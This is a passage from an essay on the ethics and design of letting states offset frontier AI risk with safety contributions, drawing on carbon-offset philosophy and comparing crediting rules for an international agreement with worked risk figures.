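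Berkey (2024), in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, sets out the baselines used to reach this verdict. A package of actions is permissible only if it adds no excessive risk compared with any of them. Here are three, applied to C's package, which leaves the world with a risk of 5.25 per cent. A fourth combines these three.

| Baseline | The world C is compared with | Risk in that world | Risk C adds |
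|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | C neither develops frontier AI nor publishes the tool | 6% | −0.75 points |
| Moralized | C publishes the tool because it already has a duty to, and does nothing else | 4.5% | 0.75 points |
| Attributional | C does neither, and A and B don't create the risk that the tool prevented | 4.5% | 0.75 points |

The moralized baseline is hard to dispute. If the people downstream have already paid a boater to remove toxin, he can't also use that work to excuse his own pollution. Likewise, C can't offset its development with a tool it already owes to the other states.

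The attributional baseline is more controversial. It gives C no credit for making A's development safer, even though standard carbon projects do something similar when they supply other people with cleaner cookstoves. It would probably give C credit for supplying respirators or repairing software, which protect people without changing what A does. This distinction is odd from the perspective of anyone whose life is in danger, because both kinds of help reduce the risk equally.

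Berkey illustrates the oddity with a river that already contains 1,000 units of toxin. A boater who will add 100 units has $100 to spend on offsetting. Extracting 100 units would cost the full $100, while Ned, who also plans to add 100 units, would stay at home if paid $50.

- If the boater spends $100 on extraction, the river ends up with 1,100 units, because Ned still goes out.
- If he pays Ned $50 and spends nothing else, it also ends up with 1,100.
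- If he pays Ned $50 and spends the other $50 on extraction, it ends up with 1,050.

Barry and Cullity's baselines permit the first plan and forbid the third, although the third is better for the town and costs the boater no more. Berkey thinks the real problem is using another person's intended wrongdoing to get an excuse, or to get one cheaply. He would require the boater to spend at least what it would cost to extract his own toxin, in whatever way lowers the total danger most. If extraction is impossible, the boater has to stay at home.

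For C, this would mean working out what it would cost to remove the risk from its own development. If that is $10 billion, and C could get the same reduction by helping A for $2 billion, C may help A but may not keep the other $8 billion. Berkey also argues that offsets are cheap partly because so few people buy them, and that a buyer should pay what they would cost if everyone who ought to buy them did. A frontier state could then no longer argue that, because the world spends so little on safety, a small contribution is enough to offset the risk it imposes.

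Chappell (2020), in *Who's Responsible for Offset Harms?*, doubts that the person who pays off a neighbour is the wrongdoer. In his version, a polluter pays her neighbour not to dump waste in a river and then dumps her own, which ruins a farm. Chappell calls the answer that she is responsible "importantly mistaken", even though she alone dumped waste.

Baras takes the middle position that getting others to do what they ought to have done anyway is worthwhile but counts for less as an offset. He finds it natural that a polluter who paid off a neighbour should help compensate the victims, while one who extracted her own toxin needn't. This seems about right for C's tool. It also matters whether A had a duty to make its models safer without help, which an agreement could settle by setting a minimum standard. C would then get less credit for helping A meet the standard than for helping A exceed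 it.

### When the protection comes too late or goes to other people

John and colleagues deny that carbon offsets prevent harm at all. Weather is chaotic, so adding gas in one place and removing it in another changes where storms and droughts strike decades later, and therefore who lives and who dies. Barry and Cullity accept this, but reply that nobody's prospects are worse as long as nobody can tell in advance who will gain or lose. Baras adds that if the weather is so sensitive, even a person who emits nothing changes who suffers, so the objection gives no reason to prefer emitting nothing over emitting and offsetting.

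John and colleagues answer the argument from prospects with a counterexample. A mercenary fires into the air so that her bullets will come down on a crowd of civilians. She regrets this and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd before the bullets land. She can't predict who will be hit or who will pick up the vest. The vest lowers everybody's risk by as much as the bullets raised it, so nobody's prospects are worse, but she has still plainly done wrong.

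The example shows that unchanged prospects can't excuse every act, but whether it condemns C is less clear. The mercenary shoots to kill, while frontier developers hope no catastrophe happens and expect their systems to do some good. Barry and Cullity claim only that a proper offset removes the complaint about imposed risk, and they allow that an act may be wrong for other reasons.

Delay is a more practical worry. Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, points out that a flight warms the planet well before newly planted trees have absorbed its emissions, creating a period of extra danger that not flying would have avoided. Barry and Cullity think this period is too short to matter. On Broome's estimate, one person's lifetime emissions take about six months of life from other people. Emissions last for more than a thousand years, so if the offsets come a year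 late, the remaining harm is a thousandth of those six months, or about four hours. By comparison, Barry and Cullity calculate that 50 years of driving in the United States takes about 80 hours of life from young pedestrians.

AI safety tools last for a limited time. If C's new models add risk for two years before other models replace them, and the safety tool arrives after the first year, half of the added risk is never offset.

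### Whether it is better to refrain

Baras thinks that not emitting is better than emitting and offsetting, even when the offset is perfectly timed. One reason is uncertainty, since a person who emits nothing can be sure of having added nothing. Another is that emitting involves a person in harm. He illustrates this with a reservoir that many people are secretly poisoning. One person adds some toxin and removes the same amount, while another adds none. The water is equally dangerous either way, but Baras thinks it is significantly better not to have taken part in the poisoning.

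Mintz-Woo treats refraining as the natural default, much as someone who can't decide whether to buy a lottery ticket should keep the money. He also notes that many philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it. A state that stays out of frontier development may allow its rivals to endanger the world, but it doesn't itself endanger the world.

These arguments weaken as the net benefit grows. Baras agrees that emitting and offsetting is preferable if it leaves much less gas in the atmosphere than not emitting would. Mintz-Woo describes a moderate view on which people may shift harm from some to others if doing so reduces the total, which rules out an offset that only breaks even. C's package meets this condition because it reduces total risk by 0.75 points.

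It is harder for C to explain why it can't publish the tool and also refrain from imposing the risk, which would be safer still. John and colleagues observe that someone who can afford to offset a harm can nearly always make the same donation without doing the harm. If the standard is the best available outcome, the donation doesn't excuse the harm. They allow an exception where the harmful act is the only way to pay for the good one, as when a business trip earns the money for the donation, but they doubt that this is really offsetting, since it looks more like choosing the lesser evil.

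C may say it is in this position because taxes on its AI companies pay for the public laboratory, but it would have to show that its government couldn't find the money elsewhere. If C says its researchers need frontier models, it faces Hendrycks and Mazeika's reply that others can build them.

Other states might also offer C an offset that it doesn't deserve. If they expect C to develop frontier AI regardless, and to keep the tool secret unless rewarded, they must choose between a 7 per cent risk and a 5.25 per cent risk. They could sensibly take the deal without agreeing that C has done its duty. John and colleagues make a related point about a miser who knows he will give to charity only if he first does something to feel guilty about. Some theories would permit the bad act because it leads to the donation. But that is a poor excuse from the miser himself, who could simply give the money.

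### Acts that no offset can excuse

One AI researcher has written that nothing can offset building a system that could end the world. Most people feel similarly about some crimes. John and colleagues describe an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside, then donates enough to fire safety in poor countries to prevent at least as many deaths. Hardly anyone would say the donation made the arson permissible.

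They turn this into a proof that five plausible claims can't all be true:

1. People can make at least one wrongful act permissible by preventing similar harm to others.
2. Some acts are so wrong that no offset can make them permissible.
3. If an offset can excuse one act, some offset can excuse an act that is only negligibly worse.
4. Seriousness is transitive: if one wrong is at least as serious as a second, and the second as a third, then the first is at least as serious as the third.
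5. There are no large gaps in the scale of seriousness.

The argument starts with a minor wrong that somebody can offset. The last two claims imply that a series of tiny steps leads from that wrong to murder. By the third claim, each step can be offset if the one before it can, so murder can be offset too, which contradicts the second claim. John and colleagues conclude that the first claim is false. A passenger who flies may well have a duty to pay for tree planting, but paying doesn't make the flight permissible.

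The steps are easy to construct for AI. C could build a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, then one with a two-in-a-million chance, and so on up to near certainty. One could answer that some wrongs, such as intentional killing, belong to a different class from the rest. John and colleagues reply that an act can have any probability of being a murder, so the seriousness of acts still rises smoothly.

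I think the proof is less damaging for an agreement between governments, because they can choose a limit. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is arbitrary, since driving at 51 is hardly worse, but having a limit still makes the road safer. States could allow offsets for systems below a chosen level of danger and forbid any system above it.

The additive rule also limits what C can offset through spillover to 6 points, the total risk that A and B produce. A system likely to end the world would add far more risk than that. The researcher's verdict is therefore correct for very dangerous systems, whatever one thinks of offsets in general. It is harder to defend for a system that adds a small risk, since people accept small risks to others whenever they drive.

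### Three cases

Suppose C's models help criminals break into hospital computers, and C supplies every hospital with a defence that stops these attacks. As with the repaired brake, C has prevented the harm, so nobody needs to ask whether some other benefit outweighs it. But C can't also use the defence to justify a larger model, because the reduction in its own risk can count only once. If the defence stops only four-fifths of the attacks, C is still responsible for the rest.

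Suppose C's models raise the yearly chance of a serious attack on the power supply by 1 percentage point in each of ten countries. C gives away a defence that lowers the chance by 2 points, but only the five rich countries have the equipment to run it. The increases and reductions each total 10 points, but each rich country is 1 point safer than before and each poor one is 1 point less safe.

Barry and Cullity describe a similar boater, Greg, who pollutes one river and cleans another. They can't see how he could justify himself to the people on the river he pollutes. C's defence still has some moral value. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) argues that an offset that protects only some of the people put at risk can still satisfy duties owed to those it protects. C has therefore met its duty to the five rich countries but still owes the five poor ones protection.

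The poverty of the unprotected countries makes matters worse. In *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, Berkey describes a woman whose car gives off a gas that slightly raises the risk of cancer in a wealthy neighbourhood. She has $1,000, enough to remove the gas there or the same amount from a poor neighbourhood where far more people get cancer. Berkey thinks she has wronged the wealthy residents but should help the poor ones, because people who already have more than their fair share have a weaker claim to the money. C has instead used its resources for the people with the weaker claim.

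Finally, suppose C's development adds 1 point of catastrophe risk this year. In return, C promises research that has an even chance of removing 2 points in five years' time and will otherwise achieve nothing. The expected reduction is 1 point if no catastrophe happens before then. At a risk of 7 per cent a year, the chance of five years without a catastrophe is about 70 per cent, which cuts the expected reduction to 0.7 points, less than the risk C adds.

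Some philosophers would object to the gamble itself. Baras reports an argument by Lara Buchak that it is unfair to expose people to risks without knowing how cautious they are, so anyone deciding on behalf of others should give extra weight to bad outcomes. This argument is weaker than it seems when only one outcome is at stake. An even chance of removing 2 percentage points from the probability of a catastrophe is a reduction of 1 point, and a cautious person has no reason to value it at less than that. Mintz-Woo, who also appeals to risk aversion, concedes that it is hard to apply when the same outcomes become both more and less likely.

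The better objection is that the "even chance" is C's own guess, and C benefits from it, while the added danger begins at once. C could answer this by doing the research first and expanding only if it works. Waiting would put C at a disadvantage in a race, but that disadvantage would fall on the state that wants the larger models rather than on everyone else.

### Fairness between richer and poorer states

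Only states that can already do advanced safety research can earn credits for it. A country without frontier laboratories may not mind at first, since it creates little risk and needs no offset, but the system becomes unfair when that country wants to catch up. If the common ceiling is 100 units of computing power and state A's safety work entitles it to 110, a newcomer with no safety laboratory has to stay at 100, although A has done more to create the danger. A can then use some of its extra computing power for more safety research and earn further credits. This would reverse the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities.

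The philosopher Michael Sandel objected that offsets in international climate agreements remove the stigma from polluting and weaken the sense of shared responsibility. Baras, who mentions both objections, notes that they depend largely on how people react. Governments might well resent limits more if the richest countries could earn an exemption through work that their companies found profitable anyway.

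Credits also don't settle what a state owes people it has already hurt. Jensen and Flanagan argue in *Climate Change and Compensation* (2013) that if developed countries accept a major commitment to limit climate change, they should also accept one to address or compensate actual harm in the poorest countries. By the same reasoning, a state whose AI models had helped attackers shut down a poor country's hospitals would owe that country help, however many credits the state had earned.

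But refusing credits can be unfair too. Suppose two states create the same risk by developing frontier AI. One spends $1 billion a year on safety tools and gives them to its competitors, while the other spends nothing and uses the first one's tools. A rule based only on that risk would impose the same requirements on both. The first state has given up money and perhaps a technical lead, so its government could reasonably ask why it should keep developing and sharing the tools.

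Part of the difficulty is that a state can sacrifice a lot and achieve little, or the reverse. A billion dollars may mean less to a large economy than $10 million to a small one, yet it will usually buy more safety. Rewarding results therefore favours rich states, while rewarding sacrifice gives credit for work that may protect nobody. An offset has to give the most weight to results, but grants and public recognition can take more account of what a state gave up.

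A scheme would also be fairer if it counted contributions that poorer states are well placed to make. They can test models in languages that the big developers neglect, or run disease surveillance where an outbreak might otherwise spread unnoticed. This work may lower risk more than another paper from a frontier laboratory, and it doesn't require a large data centre.

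## Ways to write credits into an agreement

The wording of a crediting rule affects how states behave as well as how much they owe. Five rules cover most of the possibilities:

- Separate duties: each state keeps its frontier development under a ceiling and pays into a common safety fund. Its own safety work reduces neither duty.
- Contributions in kind: a state's safety work counts towards what it owes the fund but doesn't affect its ceiling.
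- Capped offset: safety work raises a state's ceiling, but the parties count only part of the work and limit the increase.
- Full offset: all of the work counts, at a fixed exchange rate between risk and computing power.
- Adoption by the least safe: a state gets credit only when the least safe participant adopts its measure.

The three-state example can show how these options differ. Suppose the agreement lets A, B and C each use up to 100 units of computing power for frontier training, and each state's risk rises in proportion to the units it uses. At the ceiling, their yearly risks are 4, 2 and 1 per cent respectively. C has a tool that cuts the risk of any state that adopts it by a quarter.

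### Keeping the two duties apart

With separate duties, C stays at 100 units whether or not its tool works. If the fund pays for the tool and everybody adopts it, additive risk falls from 7 to 5.25 per cent. If the tool is useless, the risk stays at 7 per cent. Inspectors only have to measure computing power and check that the payments arrive.

A state does best under this rule by paying the minimum and keeping its useful findings to itself. C gains nothing by publishing a tool it has already built, unless the fund offers to buy it.

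Contributions in kind give C a reason to publish the tool, because it can subtract the tool's cost from what it owes the fund. But C can save even more by describing its existing research as safety work, so inspectors have to check what each project does as well as what it cost. If they grant too much credit, the fund receives too little money, but the ceiling does not rise.

Neither rule lowers weakest-link risk unless the money or the work reaches A. The fund has an advantage here, because its managers can pay to make the tool work on A's systems. States that choose their own contributions will probably prefer projects that suit their own laboratories.

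### How a broad category stretches

NATO's members adopted a similar arrangement for defence spending in their Hague summit declaration (NATO 2025). They committed to spending 5 per cent of GDP a year by 2035. At least 3.5 per cent of GDP must go to core defence, which has an agreed definition and requires annual plans, and up to 1.5 per cent can go to related purposes. The declaration mentions infrastructure, civil preparedness and innovation, among others, but the words "inter alia" leave the list open.

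Perot (2025) calls the second category essentially "a creative accounting exercise" to reach the 5 per cent that President Trump wanted. Italy's government was considering counting a €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily. Perot also notes that the annual plans apparently leave out the 1.5 per cent, so allies would have less chance to object to such a project.

NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) expected five members to reach the 3.5 per cent target that year and 17 to reach the 1.5 per cent target. The 1.5 per cent target is lower, and most countries already spend heavily on roads and networks, so the difference doesn't prove that anybody padded the figures. But a target that existing spending already meets brings little new spending. The Atlantic Council's *NATO needs to define the substance of its 1.5 percent pledge* asks for common guidelines that make the goal "neither unattainable nor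 already met". It estimates that 1.5 per cent of the members' combined GDP is about $825 billion a year, and it would let governments count some private spending towards the goal.

Even checking a total can be difficult. In November 2026, Italian officials claimed that the country's spending on defence and domestic security had reached 2.8 per cent of GDP. Kington (2026) reports in *Buried in Italy's budget, officials see Rome meeting NATO spending target* that the numbers do not appear in that year's defence budget.

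An AI agreement with an equally open list might let a state count a new data centre because safety researchers use part of it. But NATO's wording usefully sets an upper limit on the broad category and a lower limit on the narrow one, so Italy must still spend 3.5 per cent on core defence however many bridges it builds. Parties to an AI agreement could similarly require a minimum of work that does little for capability, such as private tests of other countries' models, and limit how much reliability research a state can count. An offset would remove this protection, since a state could then use a dubious safety project to justify larger training runs.

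### Exchanging safety work for computing power

Suppose a full offset gives a state one extra unit of computing power for every 0.01 percentage points of risk it removes in other states, which is the risk each unit of C's computing power creates without the tool. C's tool removes 1.5 points in A and B, so C gets 150 extra units and can use 250. Its own risk, which the tool had cut to 0.75 per cent, rises to about 1.88 per cent, and additive risk is 6.38 per cent. This is still lower than the 7 per cent before the tool, but C's expansion has cancelled almost two-thirds of the tool's benefit.

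If the tool cuts risk by only an eighth and C gets the same credit, additive risk is 7.44 per cent. The parties would have overestimated the tool's effect by a factor of two, a small error by the standards of carbon crediting.

A fixed rate can increase risk even if the parties measure the reduction perfectly, because a unit of computing power is more dangerous in some states than in others. If A had made the same tool, A would have removed 0.75 points of risk in B and C and earned 75 units. Even with the tool, each unit would add 0.03 points of risk in A, so A's risk would rise from 3 to 5.25 per cent and the total to 7.5 per cent. The parties could instead give A one unit for every 0.04 points it removes, which would keep the total at 5.81 per cent. But they would first have to agree that A's computing power is four times as dangerous as C's.

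Full offsets also remove any fixed limit on the world's frontier training. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) explains that companies in a cap-and-trade system can trade allowances but can't create new ones. Under a full offset, states create new allowances whenever they persuade the other parties that they have reduced risk. They gain most by finding the reductions that look largest on paper, so inspectors have to check baselines, adoption, side effects and each partner's share.

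A capped offset limits the damage from mistakes. Suppose the parties count half of each reduction and never add more than 10 units to a state's ceiling. The discount reduces C's claim from 150 units to 75, and the cap reduces it to 10. Additive risk is then 5.33 per cent if the tool works and 7.1 per cent if it is useless. A worthless contribution from A could raise the total further, to 7.4 per cent.

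The cap also makes C's claim easier to check. C reaches the cap of 10 units if its tool removes 0.2 points in other states, so inspectors only have to establish that it removes at least that much. But C's best strategy is to reach the cap with as little effort as possible, so the rule gives it no reason to improve the tool further.

### Waiting for the least safe state

The last rule withholds C's credit, here also 10 units, until A adopts the tool. It suits weakest-link risk because C gains most by designing the tool around A's systems and persuading A to use it. Inspectors have to establish which state is least safe, and no government will want to be named. They also have to establish whether A relies on the tool or has only installed it.

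The rule also gives A power over C's reward. A could demand payment for adopting the tool, or refuse to adopt it to keep C's ceiling down. If C then does not publish the tool, additive risk stays at 7 per cent, although use by B and C alone would have cut it to 6.25 per cent. The parties should also exclude from credit any measures that A makes for itself, or the least safe state could earn a higher ceiling by correcting its own faults.

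The table compares the rules when all three states adopt the tool. The first percentage in each pair applies if the tool works as expected, and the second if it does nothing. Without the tool or any credits, global risk is 7 per cent under the additive rule, 6.86 per cent if risks are independent and 4 per cent under a weakest link.

| Rule | How a state gains most | What inspectors verify | Additive | Independent | Weakest link |
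|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate duties | Pays the minimum and keeps findings secret | Computing power and payments | 5.25 / 7.00 | 5.17 / 6.86 | 3.00 / 4.00 |
| Contributions in kind | Relabels existing research | Computing power, costs and the content of projects | 5.25 / 7.00 | 5.17 / 6.86 | 3.00 / 4.00 |
| Capped offset for C | Reaches the cap cheaply | Computing power and a minimum reduction in risk | 5.33 / 7.10 | 5.24 / 6.95 | 3.00 / 4.00 |
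| Full offset for C | Exaggerates reductions | Computing power and the exact reduction in risk | 6.38 / 8.50 | 6.25 / 8.27 | 3.00 / 4.00 |
| Full offset for A | Exaggerates reductions | Computing power and the exact reduction in risk | 7.50 / 10.00 | 7.37 / 9.77 | 5.25 / 7.00 |
| Adoption by the least safe, credit for C | Tailors the tool to A and neglects B | Computing power, which state is least safe and its use of the tool | 5.33 / 7.10 | 5.24 / 6.95 | 3.00 / 4.00 |

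Under a weakest link, C's extra training does no harm in these cases because C remains safer than A. But C could claim an offset for B's use of the tool even if A declines it and global risk doesn't fall, unless the agreement makes credit depend on A.

### Lower charges for careful developers

The nearest published proposals for AI mostly reward developers for their own precautions. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests that a regulator should limit the computing power available for high-stakes training runs and require permits for it. Developers could trade the permits. Independent evaluations would determine a risk multiplier for each developer, so that

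permits needed = computing power × risk multiplier

A run of 100 units would need 80 permits at a multiplier of 0.8, or 150 at a multiplier of 1.5. Developers would earn a lower multiplier by showing "stronger safeguards and lower misuse risk". The criteria don't include publishing a safety tool for others. If C gave its tool to A, A would need fewer permits, but C would benefit only from using the tool itself. The scheme therefore rewards developers for adopting safety tools and could encourage C to sell its tool instead of giving it away.

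Careful developers could also use their lower multipliers to train more. Suppose there are 300 permits and every developer's multiplier falls from 1 to 0.75. Together they can use 400 units instead of 300. Total risk stays the same if the safeguards cut the risk per unit by a quarter, and rises if they cut it by less. Better safeguards would reduce total risk only if the regulator also reduced the number of permits.

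Christoph admits that carbon markets suffered from too many permits and "questionable offsets", but points out that emissions covered by the European Union's scheme have fallen by roughly 47 per cent. Computing power is also easier to count than risk, because cloud companies already bill for it by the hour. The multiplier is the difficult part, and developers would have the most reason to influence evaluators' decisions about it. Regulators could fund public contributions by auctioning permits and spending some of the revenue on evaluation and safety work in countries that lack them.

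In *Catalytic Regulation*, Arbel (2026) proposes rewards without a ceiling on training. His proposals for the United States include tax credits for safety research, tax reductions for customers who buy certified AI systems, and preference in government contracts for companies that lead on safety. He compares the research credit to the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged rich pharmaceutical companies to work on rare diseases they had neglected.

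Most of these measures reward a company's own research or products, whether or not anyone else benefits. Two come closer to crediting public contributions. A presidential medal would require its winners to publish certain safety practices or tools, and patent rules could make companies license safety inventions to competitors for modest, equal fees. Arbel's model is Volvo, which effectively gave other carmakers the three-point seat belt in 1959 and gained a reputation for safety.

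Arbel acknowledges that governments may struggle to distinguish safety work from capability work. But he argues that AI companies wouldn't gain enough from diverting a modest subsidy to justify elaborate schemes, because they already have every incentive to invest in capability. This is a reasonable defence of a small tax credit, though a company could still claim the credit for work it had already planned. It doesn't apply to offsets, because extra training rights could be worth far more to a frontier developer than a tax credit.

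### Knowledge in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact between two states competing to develop AI. The trailing state stops its research, and the leader shares some of its discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology while checking that they aren't building weapons.

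In the model, each state decides in every period whether to pay for research. Research may produce a useful discovery, but it may also cause a failure that harms both states. After an unknown number of discoveries, one state reaches "transformative AI", a breakthrough that brings it a lasting benefit and does lasting harm to the other state. Under the pact, the leader shares one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so its lead stays the same. It keeps the final breakthrough to itself. If either state cheats, both abandon the pact for good and go back to competing.

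The leader is certain to win, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Both face fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting. In the three-state example, if B gave up frontier development in return for A's discoveries, additive risk would fall from 7 to 5 per cent. That is a bigger reduction than C's tool achieves, but weakest-link risk would stay at 4 per cent.

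Whether the pact holds depends on how far ahead the leader is and how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If these discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stop competing, sometimes without receiving anything. If they are worth more and the stakes of transformative AI are high, the pact may require a lead that is neither too small nor too large. In one case Stafford and Trager calculate, both states accept the pact when the leader is two discoveries ahead. When the leader is one ahead, the laggard prefers to race because it might win, and at three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share. If ordinary discoveries are too valuable, the pact fails regardless of the size of the lead.

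High stakes can make the leader more willing to share. When Stafford and Trager make losing less harmful in the same example, the leader refuses to share at any distance, because it has less reason to fear a race.

Paying the laggard in cash sometimes works where sharing knowledge does not, and vice versa. If the leader pays cash, it keeps pulling ahead until the laggard is no longer a threat, and then it has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race. *The IAEA Solution* also finds that the pact doesn't require perfect monitoring. For example, a laggard may decide against secret research if transformative AI is far off or failures would be very harmful.

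The precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet draft, and accepted the treaty after negotiators added guarantees of access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries are able to make nuclear weapons but only nine have, although alliances and security guarantees also contributed to this restraint. However, Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to seek weapons, while one of the studies they cite also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

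Under the pact, the leader shares knowledge with one competitor in return for that competitor's restraint. The pact gives no credit for public contributions or for a developer's own precautions. The threat to stop sharing works only with knowledge that the leader can withhold. If C has already put its tool online, C can't take it away from a laggard that resumes racing. A state might therefore have to choose between publishing a discovery and using it to persuade one rival to stop racing. It is usually better to publish discoveries that mainly make AI safer, since the world benefits even when a cheating rival uses them.

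### A jointly funded safety project

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion project. The project would bring together leading researchers and give them large amounts of computing power and access to advanced models. It would publish safety-relevant findings, while members could jointly own other inventions or license them cheaply.

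Ho and colleagues describe the project as a way for members to contribute collectively to a public good that might otherwise lack funds. They do not propose relaxing any limits on a member's own AI development, so the project would fit either separate duties or contributions in kind. A state could pay its share in money, or perhaps lend engineers and computing power.

Access to models may be harder to obtain than money. Companies might fear that visiting researchers would copy a model's weights or learn how to reproduce it. Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers could develop many evaluations through an ordinary online connection to a model. Interpretability researchers need the weights, but perhaps not those of the newest and most sensitive model. An agreement could count such access as a contribution in kind, so that frontier states could offer something useful without raising their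 ceilings.

The project might also draw safety researchers away from the companies developing the most dangerous systems. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments as a remedy. A credit for each researcher sent to the project would make the problem worse if companies did not replace the people they lost.

### Reviewing and withdrawing credits

Credits need regular review because safety tools can stop working on new models. Governments already face a similar problem with computing thresholds, because more efficient algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for keeping thresholds up to date. One draft treaty would have its parties meet at least once a year to revise the thresholds, and other researchers recommend revising them as often as every couple of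 months.

To renew a credit each year, a state would have to show that developers still use the tool and that it works on their current models. Reviewers should also act between annual reviews when circumstances change, for instance when a major developer drops the tool or a tester finds a serious fault. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a similar approach for AI models, scoring them somewhat as banking regulators weight a bank's assets by risk. A coordinator would rescore a model whenever its reach changed, such as when a company connected it to more systems. The paper also proposes a minimum reach score for highly capable models, so that confining one in a test environment doesn't make it count as harmless. A minimum duty for every frontier state would likewise prevent credits from reducing its obligations to zero.

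If people stop using a tool, its credit should shrink, but a cap can prevent this. C's claim was worth 75 units after the discount. If use of its tool fell by 80 per cent, the claim would still be worth 15 units, which is above the cap, so C would keep the full 10 and have little reason to maintain the tool. The parties could avoid this by applying the 80 per cent cut to the capped credit, which would fall from 10 units to 2.

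If a tool proves harmful, ending the credit may not be enough. C may already have used its extra units to train a model, and lowering its ceiling the next year won't remove that model. It would be safer to release the units in instalments as evidence accumulates. Bornstein and Bedi mention a deposit that AI companies would get back with interest if their model caused no safety problems within a set period. A state could similarly pay a deposit when it claims an offset and lose it if the tool turns out to be dangerous. The agreement should also let inspectors restrict a model that a state trained with units it gained through a false claim.

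Harsh penalties could encourage states to hide faults. If C finds a problem and promptly reports it, it should lose future credit but keep its deposit. If C conceals the problem, it should lose the deposit and give up enough computing power in later years to make up for the extra units.

The parties also have to decide who can end a credit. C can block the withdrawal of its own credit indefinitely if withdrawal requires consensus, while a consensus rule for renewal lets A end the credit out of rivalry. A panel that decides by majority, without members from C or its main competitors, would avoid both problems. Scholefield and colleagues recommend giving an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause dangerous development, and the same network could supply the panel's experts. They also warn that current evaluations can't certify that a system is safe, so a tool that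 passes one review should still be reviewed again.

The timing of reviews can affect behaviour too. NATO will review its spending plan in 2029, and Perot suggests that reluctant members may do as little as possible until then, because President Trump's term ends that year. Frequent reviews make it harder for states to wait for a friendlier government, but they also make credits less dependable. A state may not spend ten years developing a safety method if it could lose the reward after one year. Grants paid during the research would reduce that uncertainty without promising the state extra computing power before anyone knows whether the method works.
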